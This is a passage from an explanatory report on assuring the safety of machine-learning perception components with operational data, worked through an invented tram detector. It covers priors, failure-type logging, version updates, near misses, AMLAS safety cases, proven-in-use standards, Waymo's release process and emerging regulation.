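| Always fails in winter, but in only 1 in 10,000 in summer | 10% | 0% |

The last row is absurd, but the assessor's stated beliefs don't exclude it. The second row shows why winter driving can provide only limited evidence of safety. A car that is safe in winter but unsafe in summer would pass any number of winter scenarios, so only summer driving can show that it is unsafe.

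The result therefore depends heavily on the belief that summer is no worse. If the assessor were certain of this, the second and fourth rows would disappear and the lowest confidence would rise to about 0.92. This improvement is larger than the one from the 1,000 winter scenarios under this prior.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues base the 90% belief on a fall in the share of adverse scenarios, from 14% in winter to 9% in summer, but they reached 90% by judgement rather than calculating it from those shares. Summer might bring fewer wet roads but more children playing near the track, and the children could be harder to detect. A tram operator could test the belief by comparing miss rates on labelled clips from both seasons, although this can't show whether very rare failures are equally rare in both.

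### When the log omits the type of failure

The calculations so far treat all failures alike. A driver might report only "detector error", without saying whether the detector missed a person or reported one who wasn't there. Salako and Muhammad examined how much this lack of detail matters for the safety monitor that can allow a car's planned movement or intervene.

If the monitor has never failed, an assessor needs the same number of correct decisions for 95% confidence whether or not the log distinguishes types of failure.

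After a single failure, an assessor who ignores the type of failure can greatly underestimate how much further operation is needed. In the paper's example, the assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor makes at most about one error in nine billion decisions. The monitor then fails once after roughly 900 billion correct decisions. If the assessor knows the type of failure, regaining 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion further correct decisions. An assessor who ignores the type would calculate about a thousandth of that number.

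The type of error affects how much confidence falls, because a good monitor may be far less likely to make one type than the other. For example, if a good monitor might occasionally raise a false alarm but would almost never miss a danger, one miss is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. If the log records only "one failure", the calculation has to allow that it may have been a false alarm, and confidence falls much less than it would for a known miss.

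The 10 trillion figure depends on the assumption that each type of error has some minimum probability, which Salako and Muhammad set at one in a quadrillion decisions. Without this assumption, a good monitor could have zero probability of making one type of error. In the worst case, a single error of that type would then reduce confidence in the monitor to zero, and no number of later successes could restore it. Someone using a log that doesn't record failure types would miss this and could conclude that confidence could recover.

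These extreme numbers come from illustrative targets and worst-case priors, so they do not predict how long a real trial would take. They do show that ignoring a missing detail is not cautious. An assessor who doesn't know the failure types should repeat the calculation for every possible combination (for two failures, these are two misses, two false alarms, or one of each) and use the lowest result. The tram operator can usually avoid this, because reviewers can identify each failure's type from the stored video and detector output.

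### Credit for earlier versions

On a strict view, an update resets the count to zero. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to periods between significant software updates or changes in operating conditions. The case for resetting is particularly strong for learned components, because retraining can introduce new errors even when it improves the overall score.

An operator that updated its detector every month and discarded all earlier evidence each time would never have more than 25,000 hours of evidence from the fleet, however long it had run trams safely. Littlewood and colleagues showed in 2020 how evidence from an old system can support confidence in its replacement if the assessor has grounds to believe the replacement is no worse. Later studies extended this approach to automated vehicles. The winter and summer example uses the same kind of belief, but applying it to software changes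 remains future work.

How much credit the old version deserves depends on how well the operator can measure the difference between versions. For a perception component, replay makes this possible. The new version can fail where the old one also failed, or where the old one succeeded, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of newly introduced failures

Suppose the old tram detector had a valid limit of one dangerous miss in 100,000 hours, and the fleet meets 6,000 people on the track a year, or one every 50 hours. The operator replays 3,000 independent encounters that the old version handled correctly, and the new version handles them all. At 95% confidence, the new version fails in at most one in 1,000 such encounters, or one in 50,000 hours. Adding the two limits gives a limit for the new version of one dangerous miss in about 33,000 hours, with at least 90% confidence because either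 limit could be wrong.

A month of silent running by the new version alone would give a limit of only one failure in about 8,300 hours. Reaching one in 33,000 at 95% confidence would take four months without a failure, so the old evidence is worth having. The resulting limit is still only a third as good as the old version's, because 3,000 encounters cannot rule out rarer new failures.

The calculation also requires encounters that the developers did not use for training and that are representative of service, not just braking clips. Replay cannot measure a planner's new failures in this way, and the strict view is much harder to avoid for a planner.

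Releasing an update in stages limits the damage if the belief that it is an improvement turns out to be wrong. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which safe operation by a small fleet provides the confidence needed to expand the fleet. The tram operator could use hours of safe operation from its first ten connected trams to decide when to connect the others.

### Near misses

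A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not, such as a tram stopping less than a metre from a child. Near misses are a leading indicator, meaning they can show a change sooner than collisions do. If the fleet's near misses rose from 20 one year to 40 the next with the same traffic and recording rules, chance would be an unlikely explanation, even if neither year had a collision.

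Evidence other than crash records can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction zones. *Data* notes that federal records showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix. The company must therefore have relied on other evidence there.

Turning near misses into an accident rate is harder. The operator needs to know what share of them end in a collision:

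collision rate = rate of near misses, including those that end in a collision × share that end in a collision

Estimating the share of near misses that become collisions to within a factor of two at 95% confidence would take about eight collisions, and a safe tram fleet may not have that many in decades. The share can also change when the component changes. Suppose a fleet has 40 near misses a year, each with a one in 200 chance of becoming a collision, or 0.2 collisions a year. A new detector halves the near misses to 20 by preventing mild cases that drivers would have handled anyway. If each remaining case has a one in 100 chance of becoming a collision, the fleet still has 0.2 collisions a year.

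A low count of near misses may also mean that nobody noticed them, as with the man in dark clothes. Salako and Muhammad leave near misses and severity out of their model, which classes each decision as correct or as one of two types of failure. An operator can use near misses to find faults and to reject a version that produces more near misses, but it cannot count their absence as additional collision-free hours beyond the 300,000 it already has.

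## Using operational data in a safety case

To judge the tram detector, a regulator needs to know not only that it ran for 300,000 hours without a reported miss, but also where the trams ran, how reviewers would have noticed a miss, and what protects people when the detector fails. A safety case connects these facts to a conclusion about safety.

### From evidence to a claim

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the detector reports a person on the track in time for the tram to stop". Evidence is a record that helps show whether the claim is true, such as a test report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and under what assumptions. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram that divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is supported directly by evidence.

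*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety argument for a machine-learning component. The method has six stages, each with a template for its part of the argument.

1. Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole system and work out which of them the component must meet.
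2. They translate these into requirements that they can measure on data, covering both accuracy and robustness to conditions such as fog.
3. They write data requirements, then collect and check the data.
4. Developers train candidate models, record their decisions and choose one using internal test data.
5. The chosen model faces verification data that the developers have not used.
6. Engineers test the model on the hardware it will run on and monitor it in service.

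The translation in stage 2 can produce a requirement that a component meets even though it misses some objects every time. In the earlier stop-sign example, the component must detect a sign in 95% of the frames where one stands within 80 metres. If engineers pool all the frames, a detector could reach 95% by finding 95 of 100 signs in every frame where they appear and never finding the other five, so a car would drive past those five signs without stopping.

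Another requirement in the example allows a false stop sign in just under 1% of frames. At 15 frames a second, that could mean one about every seven seconds. The car would be safe only if its braking software waited until several frames showed a sign, and false signs rarely lasted that long. AMLAS does not cover the braking software, so Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with a method for the whole system.

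Stage 3 has four claims about the data. The data are relevant if they resemble what the component will receive in service, and complete if they cover the listed conditions. Accuracy concerns how the data are labelled and processed. The data are balanced if each class, such as each type of sign, has enough examples.

Verification data should over-represent difficult but realistic cases, and need not be balanced or complete. The tram operator therefore also needs a random test set to estimate failure rates.

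Researchers have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends sepsis treatment, a satellite wildfire alert and a car's emergency braking for pedestrians. Applying it to a prostate cancer tool already in clinical use helped reveal that the tool could diagnose cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed. These cases show that engineers can use the method, but not that systems with such safety cases injure fewer people. Paterson and colleagues also say it remains unclear how to define precise safety metrics or justify the four data properties on safety grounds.

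### Where operational evidence fits

Each kind of evidence supports a narrow claim, and each has an assumption that a reviewer should try to break.

| Operational evidence | Claim it can support | Assumption to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, calibration and version records | The recordings resemble what the detector will receive | Nobody moved or updated the camera without recording it |
| Comparison of the archive with service conditions | The data cover the approved conditions | The list includes every condition that affects the detector |
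| Repeat labelling of a random sample | The correct answers are accurate enough | Reviewers and detector make different mistakes |
| Replay of clips kept out of training | The detector recognises people in time | The clips are new to it, and its output would not have changed them |
| Closed-loop simulation | Braking earlier avoids the collision | The simulator is accurate in cases nobody recorded |
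| Silent running | The detector works on the tram's computer and rarely raises false alarms | Drivers will behave the same once it can brake |
| Hours without a failure | The failure rate is below a limit | Somebody would have noticed every failure |
| Monitoring after release | The earlier claims are still true | An alarm would come early enough to act on |

### An argument for the tram detector

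Suppose the invented fleet met 6,000 people on the track during the silent year. Drivers braked hard for 3,000 of them, and the recorder kept all of those encounters. The random sample contained 30 of the other 3,000. The operator could then argue as follows.

| Part of the argument | The operator's statement (invented) |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Connecting the detector to the brakes makes collisions with people less likely, without an unacceptable number of unnecessary brakings |
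| Operating conditions | Existing lines, with a driver, by day or under street lighting, without fog or snow |
| Data | The clips passed the integrity checks and cover every listed condition. Two people labelled each test clip without seeing the detector's output |
| Replay | The detector reported the person in time in all 600 independent encounters kept out of training |
| Silent running | No dangerous miss in the 3,000 hard-braking encounters or the 30 from the random sample, and 240 unnecessary brakings in 300,000 hours |
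| Statistical limits (95% confidence) | Dangerous misses in at most 0.1% of hard-braking encounters and 9.5% of the others; at most 0.89 unnecessary brakings per 1,000 hours, against a limit of 1 |
| Remaining doubt | People whom both driver and detector overlook, conditions missing from the list, and drivers who come to rely on the detector |
| Independent protection | The driver can brake at any time, and the detector cannot release the brakes |

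Because the driver stays in control, a person the detector misses is in no more danger than today, provided that the driver stays as alert as before. Suppose drivers now fail to brake in time for six people a year. If the detector saved 90% of these people, drivers would have to fail ten times as often to cancel the benefit. But the detector might save fewer, because both it and drivers may overlook people in dark clothes. If it saved only half, the benefit would disappear if drivers failed twice as often.

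The operator cannot tell from the silent run which figure is more accurate, so it should release the detector in stages and measure how late drivers brake. A laser scanner that could trigger the brakes separately would add protection that does not depend on the driver's attention. The operator would still have to check whether rain or fog affects the scanner and the camera at the same time.

### Three challenges to the argument

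A reviewer could first question the recording rule, because the 3,000 hard-braking encounters include only people to whom a driver reacted. Most of the 30 encounters in the random sample probably also show people whom the driver saw and avoided gently. The operator therefore has to drop any figure for how many people the detector would save when drivers overlook them. It can still claim that the detector adds some protection, if drivers stay alert. A random sample of 300 encounters without a miss would lower the 9.5% limit to 1%, but collecting it would take ten years at the present sampling rate.

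The labels can also be challenged, because both reviewers may have overlooked a person the detector also missed. One such case in the random sample would change the result from no misses in 30 encounters to one in 31, and raise the limit from 9.5% to about 14%. A third reviewer watching the same dark video might not help, but laser scanners on some of the trams would let the operator check part of the sample.

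The camera change weakens the evidence more. Half of the trams have the new camera, so each type accounts for only 150,000 of the silent hours. If the encounters divide evenly, both limits double for each type, to about 0.2% and 18%. Pooling the data from both cameras can also hide a failure. If 160 of the 240 unnecessary brakings happened on the refitted trams, those trams would have a rate of 1.07 per 1,000 hours, above the operator's limit. The operator should then restrict the claim to trams with the old camera until it has corrected the detector for the new one.

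### Proven in use

Safety standards have long allowed engineers to justify an existing part by its record in service. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, calls such a part "proven in use". The part must have a clearly restricted function, and the record must concern one specific configuration, used under conditions the same as or very similar to those of the planned use. Engineers can count only periods in which people reliably detected and reported failures.

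IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). If a function has to act more than once a year, as the tram detector does, each level sets a limit on dangerous failures per hour. The 3/T formula gives the hours of failure-free operation needed to show, at 95% confidence, that the function meets each limit.

| Level | Dangerous failures must be rarer than | Failure-free hours needed | Years for the whole tram fleet |
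|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 1 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 10 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 100 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 1,000 |

The proven-in-use rules in ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, require about 1.2 billion hours without a relevant incident at the most demanding level, at 70% confidence. A million cars that each run for 400 hours a year would accumulate this in three years. The rules therefore suit a mass-produced controller that stays the same for years.

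A retrained component meets these conditions poorly. When a programmer changes one function in conventional software, engineers can often trace which other parts use it. But retraining can change millions of parameters at once, and nobody can tell from the new values which images the detector will now get wrong. The tram operator also cannot show that people noticed every failure. The old version's record is still partial evidence for the new version, but it is not enough to classify the new version as proven in use.

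### Re-examining only what an update affects

Repeating all six AMLAS stages after every update would be slow and expensive. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the parts of the safety case that a change does not affect and re-examining the rest.

Before release, engineers go through the safety case and build monitors for the assumptions that could become false. For example, if a speech recogniser's safety case assumes adult users, a monitor should detect children's voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess which claims the change affects and write a change impact report. They may decide to restrict where the system operates instead of retraining it. If they retrain it, they repeat the affected assurance work, update the safety case and revise the monitors.

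Suppose the tram operator adds 2,000 night clips and retrains the detector.

| Part of the safety case | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazards, operating conditions and braking distances | Keep, if nothing else on the tram changed |
| Checks and labels for the old clips | Keep |
| Data claims | Check the new clips and the new overall mix |
| Replay results | Repeat in every condition, including daytime |
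| Silent running | Repeat, at least for long enough to find faults on the tram's computer |
| Statistical limit | Recalculate, with only partial credit for the old version |

Most of the savings are in the first two rows. Picardi and colleagues take inspiration from transfer learning, in which developers freeze large parts of a network and retrain the rest. However, the retrained layers process the output of the frozen ones, so the network's answer for any image can still change. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly assuring a model that learns incrementally. For now, transfer assurance is a sensible way to organise the work, but no evidence shows how much retesting an operator can safely skip.

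### How Waymo decides on a release

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo lists the twelve criteria it uses to approve new versions. They include cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules, and interactions with pedestrians and cyclists. Some assess the car's driving, and others assess whether the company has completed its safety work.

Of the criteria, the one for predicted collision risk depends most on operational data. Waymo combines collisions and near-collisions from testing and past service with simulations of how these events could have ended. It estimates collisions per million miles at each level of severity, then compares these rates with those of human drivers and earlier releases. Data from earlier releases count if they "remain behaviorally relevant". A reviewer should challenge that judgement, because an update could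 change behaviour in the situations the old data describe.

The staff responsible for each method propose targets before the evaluation and report the results. A steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can also limit the risk of a release by restricting its operating conditions, introducing it gradually, capping the fleet's mileage or dividing the mileage between cities. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company compares its predictions with the car's actual performance after release.

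Neither publication gives the targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. They also say that nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number, so the board weighs the twelve results together, and one poor result rarely decides the outcome. Weighing them together is reasonable when the measures are imperfect, but it also makes it easier to explain away an inconvenient result. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked releases, but outsiders cannot tell how strict the process is without the targets or case details.

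### What regulators require

The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules come in two texts because countries approve vehicles differently. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

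Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that it was expected to take effect within about a month of the vote.

The manufacturer must submit a safety case, run an audited safety management system, fit a data recorder, monitor its vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the rules contain no numerical performance limits. UN News reports that automated driving must match or exceed a competent human driver, so each manufacturer will have to justify its own figures for that standard.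 Authorities can demand demonstrations or further tests if they find the argument weak.

The recorder's data must be retrievable in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret them. These records will help explain events that the system detected or someone noticed, but they may contain nothing useful about a near miss with a pedestrian the system failed to detect.

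Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. They have drafted a guidance document that covers the structure of a safety case and may be adopted in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). A British paper from October points out that some requirements have no matching provision for assessing them (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its AI, which would avoid a new approval for each model update. That would suit frequent retraining, but the authority would depend more on the company's own tests.

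The rules do not change US law automatically. Each country decides what to adopt, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. NHTSA is separately updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is accepting comments until July 2027.

The European Union already has an approval act for automated driving, which specifies the in-service data that manufacturers must report. Its AI Act adds broader duties for high-risk systems. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The systems must log events automatically, and their providers must monitor them after sale. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as safety components of water and electricity supply. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start in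 August 2028. The duties do not apply directly to cars, aircraft or mainline trains, so the EU has to add them to each sector's own rules.

US medical-device law deals with retraining more directly. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The plan describes each intended change, the data and tests for it, and its possible effects on patients. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan for the kidney model described earlier might allow retraining for a new image format if the retrained model still detected at least 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery. A change outside the plan may still need a new application.

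In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them. It asks applicants to define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and record data for monitoring in service. In November 2025, EASA opened consultation on its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint project of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE, sets out a development process for aeronautical products with machine learning. It concentrates on models that developers train and freeze before use, so a model that kept learning in flight would need a different approach.

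| Rules | Sector | What they mean for retraining |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles | The safety case must remain valid for the updated system |
| EU AI Act | Listed high-risk uses and some regulated products | Data and monitoring duties continue after an update |
| FDA change control plans | Medical devices sold in the United States | Approved changes need no new application |
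| EASA guidance and ED-324/ARP6983 | Aviation | The new model is a new version that needs its own evidence |

None of these regimes was written for trams. The UN regulation applies to categories of road vehicle (listed in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and the EU's main railway directive excludes trams. A lawyer would have to decide whether the detector falls under one of the AI Act's listed uses. The operator's national tram authority would probably judge the safety case, and could draw on all four regimes.

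### Who checks the developer's data?

The tram operator chose the clips, hired the labellers, wrote the pass rule and interpreted the results. It also wants to release the detector. Even an honest team in this position might decide that an awkward clip is too blurred to count, or that a late detection was good enough.

Waymo has its safety case written by certified safety experts who did not develop or carry out the evaluation methods. The owners of the methods then check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues say that this separation of roles reduces confirmation bias and helps to find weaknesses in the argument. However, everyone involved works for Waymo and can examine only the evidence that Waymo collected.

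IEC 61508 requires assessors to be more independent as the danger increases. An independent person may assess a SIL 1 function, while SIL 4 needs an independent organisation. But for operational data, who selects the evidence matters more than who writes the argument, because an outside assessor who reads a report on 600 clips cannot know about the clips that the developer left out.

The tram operator could easily give up some control over that selection. Before the silent run, it could register the detector's version and the pass rule with the assessor. The assessor could choose random hours to record, keep the hashes of the files and have a second team label some of the recordings. The operator's staff would still have to explain odd recordings, since an outsider may not know that a certain tram had a loose camera. They would have to give the assessor a reason for excluding any clip, and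 the report would show the results with and without that clip.

Complete independence is harder when a supplier builds the detector. In a paper in October, the United Kingdom discussed letting authorities approve automated driving systems separately from the vehicles that use them. An independent audit of the supplier could then serve several manufacturers, but the paper warns that companies might withhold information from each other. The tram operator should therefore use the purchase contract to secure access to the detector's raw outputs, version history and known failures. Without that access, neither the operator nor its assessor could check the supplier's claims against what happened on the trams.
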